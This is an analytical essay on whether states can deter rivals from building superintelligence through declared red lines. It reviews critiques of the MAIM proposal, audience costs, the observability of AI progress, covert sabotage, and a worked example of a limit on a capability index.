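Several critics expect salami tactics, in which a state advances by small steps. Wildeford and Delaney, in *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won’t work*, note that a nuclear launch is unmistakable, but the United States could approach superintelligence gradually, without giving China an obvious moment to act. Mazarr, in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, expects a thousand small steps that affect some fields well before others. An earlier response to MAIM by Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr, *Seeking stability in the competition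 for AI advantage* (2025), warned that each side would watch the other almost to the point of paranoia. Mazarr quotes their phrase for the result, "a hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

These objections lead to opposite predictions. A government may keep waiting if there is never an obvious moment to act, or it may attack too soon if it fears missing the moment. Mazarr thinks waiting is more likely as long as leaders can see that progress is gradual and uneven, but he accepts that a single profound threshold could change this.

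Jason Ross Arnold's *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (AI Frontiers, 2025) focuses on the risk of misreading a rival. American spies might see China stockpiling chips for a national cloud-computing service and conclude that it was racing to superintelligence. They might also miss a new algorithm that needed few chips. Arnold cites DeepSeek, the Chinese company whose R1 model surprised senior American officials in January 2025 even though they had followed China's AI for years. A rival could also spread false information to make its progress look slower than it was.

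Inspections would help, and Hendrycks and colleagues suggest that states could demand them by threatening sabotage. MIRI considers this circular, because a government can't credibly threaten to punish a red-line violation that it needs inspections to detect. The government could make a different threat until the rival let inspectors in, but that would be a much broader form of coercion.

MIRI would prefer to draw the line at manufacturing advanced chips or concentrating large numbers of them in data centres, because outsiders can observe these activities more easily than a model's abilities. But such a limit would also stop or delay a great deal of useful AI, and a president might find it harder to persuade voters that a half-built data centre was worth a confrontation.

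### Whether the threat would be believed

Wildeford and Delaney add that most people regard training an AI model as normal business and firing missiles at a data centre as outrageous. An attacker would also risk retaliation. In its 2018 Nuclear Posture Review, the United States said it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons, so China might decide that American dominance is a smaller risk than an attack.

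China's past threats could also make new ones less credible. In *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, Delaney notes that Beijing has issued many "final warnings" that came to little. He thinks there is about a 70 per cent chance that China would expect to lose nearly all its power if the United States alone developed superintelligence. If China did expect this, he gives a 60 per cent chance that it would delay American AI by at least six months through sabotage. If that happened, he gives a 60 per cent chance that the United States would back down instead of risking a world war. The chance of all three is therefore about 25 per cent. The figures are his personal judgments, but they show how a threat can be fairly plausible at each stage and still unlikely to work.

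The target's own public matters too. Wildeford and Delaney think that opponents could portray an American president who negotiated under a Chinese threat as weak, even if negotiating was sensible. Delaney suggests that the president could avoid this by saying that the United States was slowing down because of its own safety concerns. China would then get what it wanted without the United States admitting that the threat had worked. Schelling expected opponents to help each other with wording in this way, but here the help would make it easier to comply with the threat.

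### The case for leaving the line vague

Hendrycks and Khoja (2025), in *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, reply that MAIM does have a red line, the intelligence recursion, which would take months or years to produce superintelligence under most projections. They also argue that deterrence does not need a precise line. American generals have indicated, without specifying a threshold, that a sufficiently destructive cyberattack could bring a nuclear response, and no rival has taken down the American power grid. Laws often require people to behave "reasonably" without defining the word, and people still adjust their behaviour.

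They accept that a red line can be too vague. A rival threatened with attack if it reaches "AGI" would learn very little from the threat, because people disagree about what the term means. They propose that governments keep discussing which projects alarm them, and use small acts of sabotage as warnings when talking fails.

This is a reasonable defence of deterrence, though the power-grid example is weak evidence because rivals may have had other reasons to hold back. The argument is less helpful for audience costs. A modest chance of a terrible response may deter a rival even if the rival doesn't know what would provoke it. But voters can punish a president for a broken threat only if they can tell it was broken, and Trager and Vavreck found that voters were more forgiving when a threat was vague. The ambiguity that Hendrycks and Khoja recommend would therefore leave a president free to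 wait.

Hendrycks and Khoja also expect norms to change, so that once officials understand superintelligence, governments will have little difficulty justifying sabotage to their own citizens. If they are right, enforcing a limit would become politically easier over time, whether or not a president had publicly vowed to do it.

### Promising restraint instead

A government could also use a public commitment to calm its rival. Patell and Guest (2026), in *Demonstrating Restraint*, consider whether the United States could promise not to use powerful AI to threaten other countries' survival. If China believed the promise, it would have less reason to attack American laboratories. Mazarr proposes that each country formally commit not to attack the other's AI programme.

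Patell and Guest treat audience costs as one way to make such a promise believable, but they expect the costs to be too small. The gains from dominating the world could be enormous, so a government that intended to break its word might willingly accept the anger afterwards. They also doubt that American voters would want to punish a president for breaking a promise to an adversary if the United States seemed to benefit. Foreign governments could do little about a broken promise if they had lost the power to retaliate.

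A broken red line benefits the rival rather than the president's own country. Voters who would overlook a broken promise that benefited their country might still resent the humiliation of a broken red line. This fits the finding by Levy and colleagues that backing out of a threat lost more support than breaking a promise to stay out of a conflict.

Patell and Guest also raise the problem that a government's intentions can change, which applies equally to threats. Officials leave office or change their minds. A president who inherited a limit on a rival's AI could call it a predecessor's mistake.

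Frelinger and Mueller (2026), in *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability*, propose making American AI resilient enough to survive an attack, which would require no limit on either side's progress. A president following such a plan would have no public red line to enforce or explain away.

### What voters would know and want

If a president did declare a limit, most voters would hear about it in a speech and then hear little more unless something happened. A promise never to let China build "AI that runs itself" would be easy to remember, but it would be hard to tell whether China had built it. Using a test score as the limit would make checking easier, though hardly anyone would remember the score. People who follow politics closely might both remember the score and check it, and Tomz found that they imposed larger penalties for empty threats.

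It is unclear whether American voters would support attacking Chinese data centres to enforce a declared limit. There seems to be no good poll on the question, and worry about China or about AI in general would be a poor substitute. Delaney thinks Americans do not prioritise gaining a decisive advantage through AI, but would prioritise avoiding nuclear war if the danger seemed real. Wildeford and Delaney suggest that anti-war feeling could push a president to settle even if settling were unwise.

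People might change their answers to a hypothetical question when a real conflict is near. Americans turned against striking Syria once air strikes were close, and China could do far more damage in return than Syria could. But Americans in the seven-country experiment clearly preferred a leader who carried out a threat to one who backed down, though the enemy in that story was an unnamed invader, not China.

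### Who would expose a retreat

In a crisis over AI, members of Congress, journalists and allied governments could all draw attention to a broken promise, but much of the evidence they would need would be secret. Opposition politicians who had seen the intelligence might not be free to describe it, and those who hadn't could only accuse the president of hiding something.

American allies might disagree. Hendrycks and Khoja argue that even a country's friends would be alarmed if it started an intelligence recursion, because they too would suffer if it lost control of the process. That would give American allies a reason to object if Washington ignored a recursion in China. But allies within reach of Chinese missiles would have a strong interest in avoiding a war, and might welcome almost any explanation for not attacking.

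AI companies would be another source of information, but a company that wanted government support could gain from saying that China had passed the limit. Independent testers would be more convincing if they could get access to the Chinese model, since voters wouldn't need to trust either the president or the president's critics.

### New information

A president who wanted to back down would probably have plenty of new information to cite. Analysts could find that a stockpile of chips was for ordinary services, or that a model did worse in practice than on tests. In the survey by Levy and colleagues, citing new information made backing down more popular than carrying out the threat.

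The excuse would often be true, too. Arnold's examples show how easily a government could overestimate a rival, and nobody would want it to start a war over a mistake. But the same uncertainty can favour attacking because, as Arnold points out, a government that fears permanent defeat may decide that waiting for better evidence is too dangerous.

Voters would therefore have trouble telling a careful president from an evasive one. It might help if the president had said beforehand what evidence would count as crossing the red line and who would assess it, because voters could then see any later change to either.

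### Sabotage that nobody sees

Audience costs work poorly when a leader enforces a red line through covert sabotage, because the public can't easily tell whether the leader acted. Hendrycks and colleagues recommend cyberattacks partly because training runs are unpredictable, so sabotage is easy to disguise as an ordinary failure. A president could not claim credit for such an attack without revealing it, and could hint at having ordered one after doing nothing.

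Suppose a large training run has a 20 per cent chance of failing on its own and a 60 per cent chance if someone sabotages it. A voter thinks the president is equally likely to have ordered sabotage or done nothing. The voter should then put the chance of sabotage at 75 per cent if the run fails and 33 per cent if it succeeds. Even a voter who knew these numbers could not be sure whether the president had kept the promise, and real voters might never learn whether the run had failed.

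Hendrycks and Khoja say that MAIM doesn't depend on attribution, since a project that will probably fail is unattractive no matter who makes it fail. They are right about the rival's incentives. But they also want early sabotage to serve as a warning, and it can't do that unless the rival at least suspects that the failure was deliberate.

A president under pressure to show that the limit was serious would have to act visibly. Audience costs would then favour the more dangerous steps on the escalation ladder, such as an open cyberattack or a missile strike, over the quiet measures that Hendrycks and colleagues would try first. But sanctions would also be visible, and safer, and experiments suggest that voters give leaders some credit for milder substitutes.

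### A limit on a capability index

Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress, combines scores from many tests into its Epoch Capabilities Index. According to its September 2026 page, the highest score had been rising by about 14 points a year, or just under 1.2 points a month.

Suppose that a president declares that no Chinese model may score above 170. The best Chinese model scores 163 and is improving by 14 points a year, so it reaches the limit after six months. (The limit and the Chinese score are invented.) This is what would happen next if nobody intervened:

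| Time after reaching the limit | Points above it | What the president could say |
|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 1.2 | The difference is within the margin of error |
| 3 months | 3.5 | The tests exaggerate what the model can do in practice |
| 6 months | 7 | The limit was meant for military systems, and new export controls are the response |
| 12 months | 14 | The old limit is out of date, and the one that matters is 190 |

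After one month, China is only a twelfth as far past the limit as it will be after a year. If outsiders could be off by 3 points in either direction in their estimates, they couldn't be sure the model was over the limit until more than two and a half months had passed. The president's first explanation would then be honest.

By the end of the year, the margin of error could not plausibly explain the total change. But the change from month 11 to month 12 is still only 1.2 points, so a president who judged each month's change separately would find the last as easy to tolerate as the first.

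The president could also raise the limit before China reached it. Raising it from 170 to 177 in month five, while the Chinese model was still at about 169, would delay the crossing by another six months. Critics could complain that the president was weakening, but the president would not yet have broken a threat.

A public index would make some of these explanations harder to defend. Epoch, not the White House, would publish the scores, and a journalist could compare them with the original speech. But testers can score only the models they can access. China could appear to stay under the limit by keeping its best model secret. The president could then truthfully say that no known Chinese model had crossed the limit, even if intelligence agencies suspected that a secret one had.

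A fixed numerical limit would also become outdated. If American models improved at the same rate, they would gain 14 points in a year too, and products on sale in the United States might by then have reached the level that seemed dangerous when the limit was set. Leaders would find it hard to persuade voters to risk a war over a rival reaching that level.

The president could instead set a limit on how far ahead China may get. This is closer to what worries the strategists, because Delaney argues that the gap between countries matters more than any absolute level. At 14 points a year, a lead of 7 points is six months of progress. But measuring the gap requires two estimates, and if each could be wrong by 3 points, the gap could be wrong by 6. China could also cross the limit without speeding up, if American companies slowed down.

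### When a president would most likely enforce the limit

A president would be most likely to be locked in if the public was already hawkish about China, the president had named both a numerical limit and a military response, and a visible incident then removed any doubt that a Chinese model had crossed the limit. For example, a Chinese model might score above the limit on a public test and soon afterwards shut down part of an American company's network. Opposition politicians could then replay the speech in which the president threatened to respond.

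The earlier rule can show how these conditions combine. Suppose an open retreat loses the president 6 points of approval if everyone sees the crossing, the harm is half a point for every index point above the limit, and a strike loses 10 points. One month after the crossing, if only a twelfth of the public has noticed, tolerating it loses about 0.5 points in audience costs and 0.6 in harm. The total of 1.1 is less than the 10 points a strike would lose, so the president does nothing.

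Now suppose the incident convinces everybody. The audience cost rises to the full 6 points, and the total loss from tolerating the crossing rises to 6.6, which is still less than the 10 points a strike would lose. If the public is also hawkish enough to reduce the political loss from a strike to 6, the president attacks. Without the declaration, tolerating the same crossing would have lost only 0.6 points, so in this case the declaration changes the president's decision.

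An incident serious enough to convince everybody would probably also frighten people. If it added 6 points to the harm, the president would attack with or without a declared limit. A vow would therefore be hardest to escape when it might be least needed, as the argument over Kennedy's warning about Cuba suggests.

### When a president would most likely redefine it

A leader could redefine the limit most easily if it was a general phrase, the evidence was secret, and Chinese AI improved steadily without causing any harm that Americans could see. The public would fear a war more than a slightly better Chinese model, and allies would be relieved.

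China could make it even easier by using the incident channel to say that people still supervised the new system. The president could then describe the exchange, perhaps accurately, as a success for diplomacy.

The danger for the president would come later, if an intelligence official leaked a different assessment or China released a model plainly far over the old limit. A president who had raised the limit openly and given reasons would be harder to accuse of lying, but China would have learned that the limit could move.
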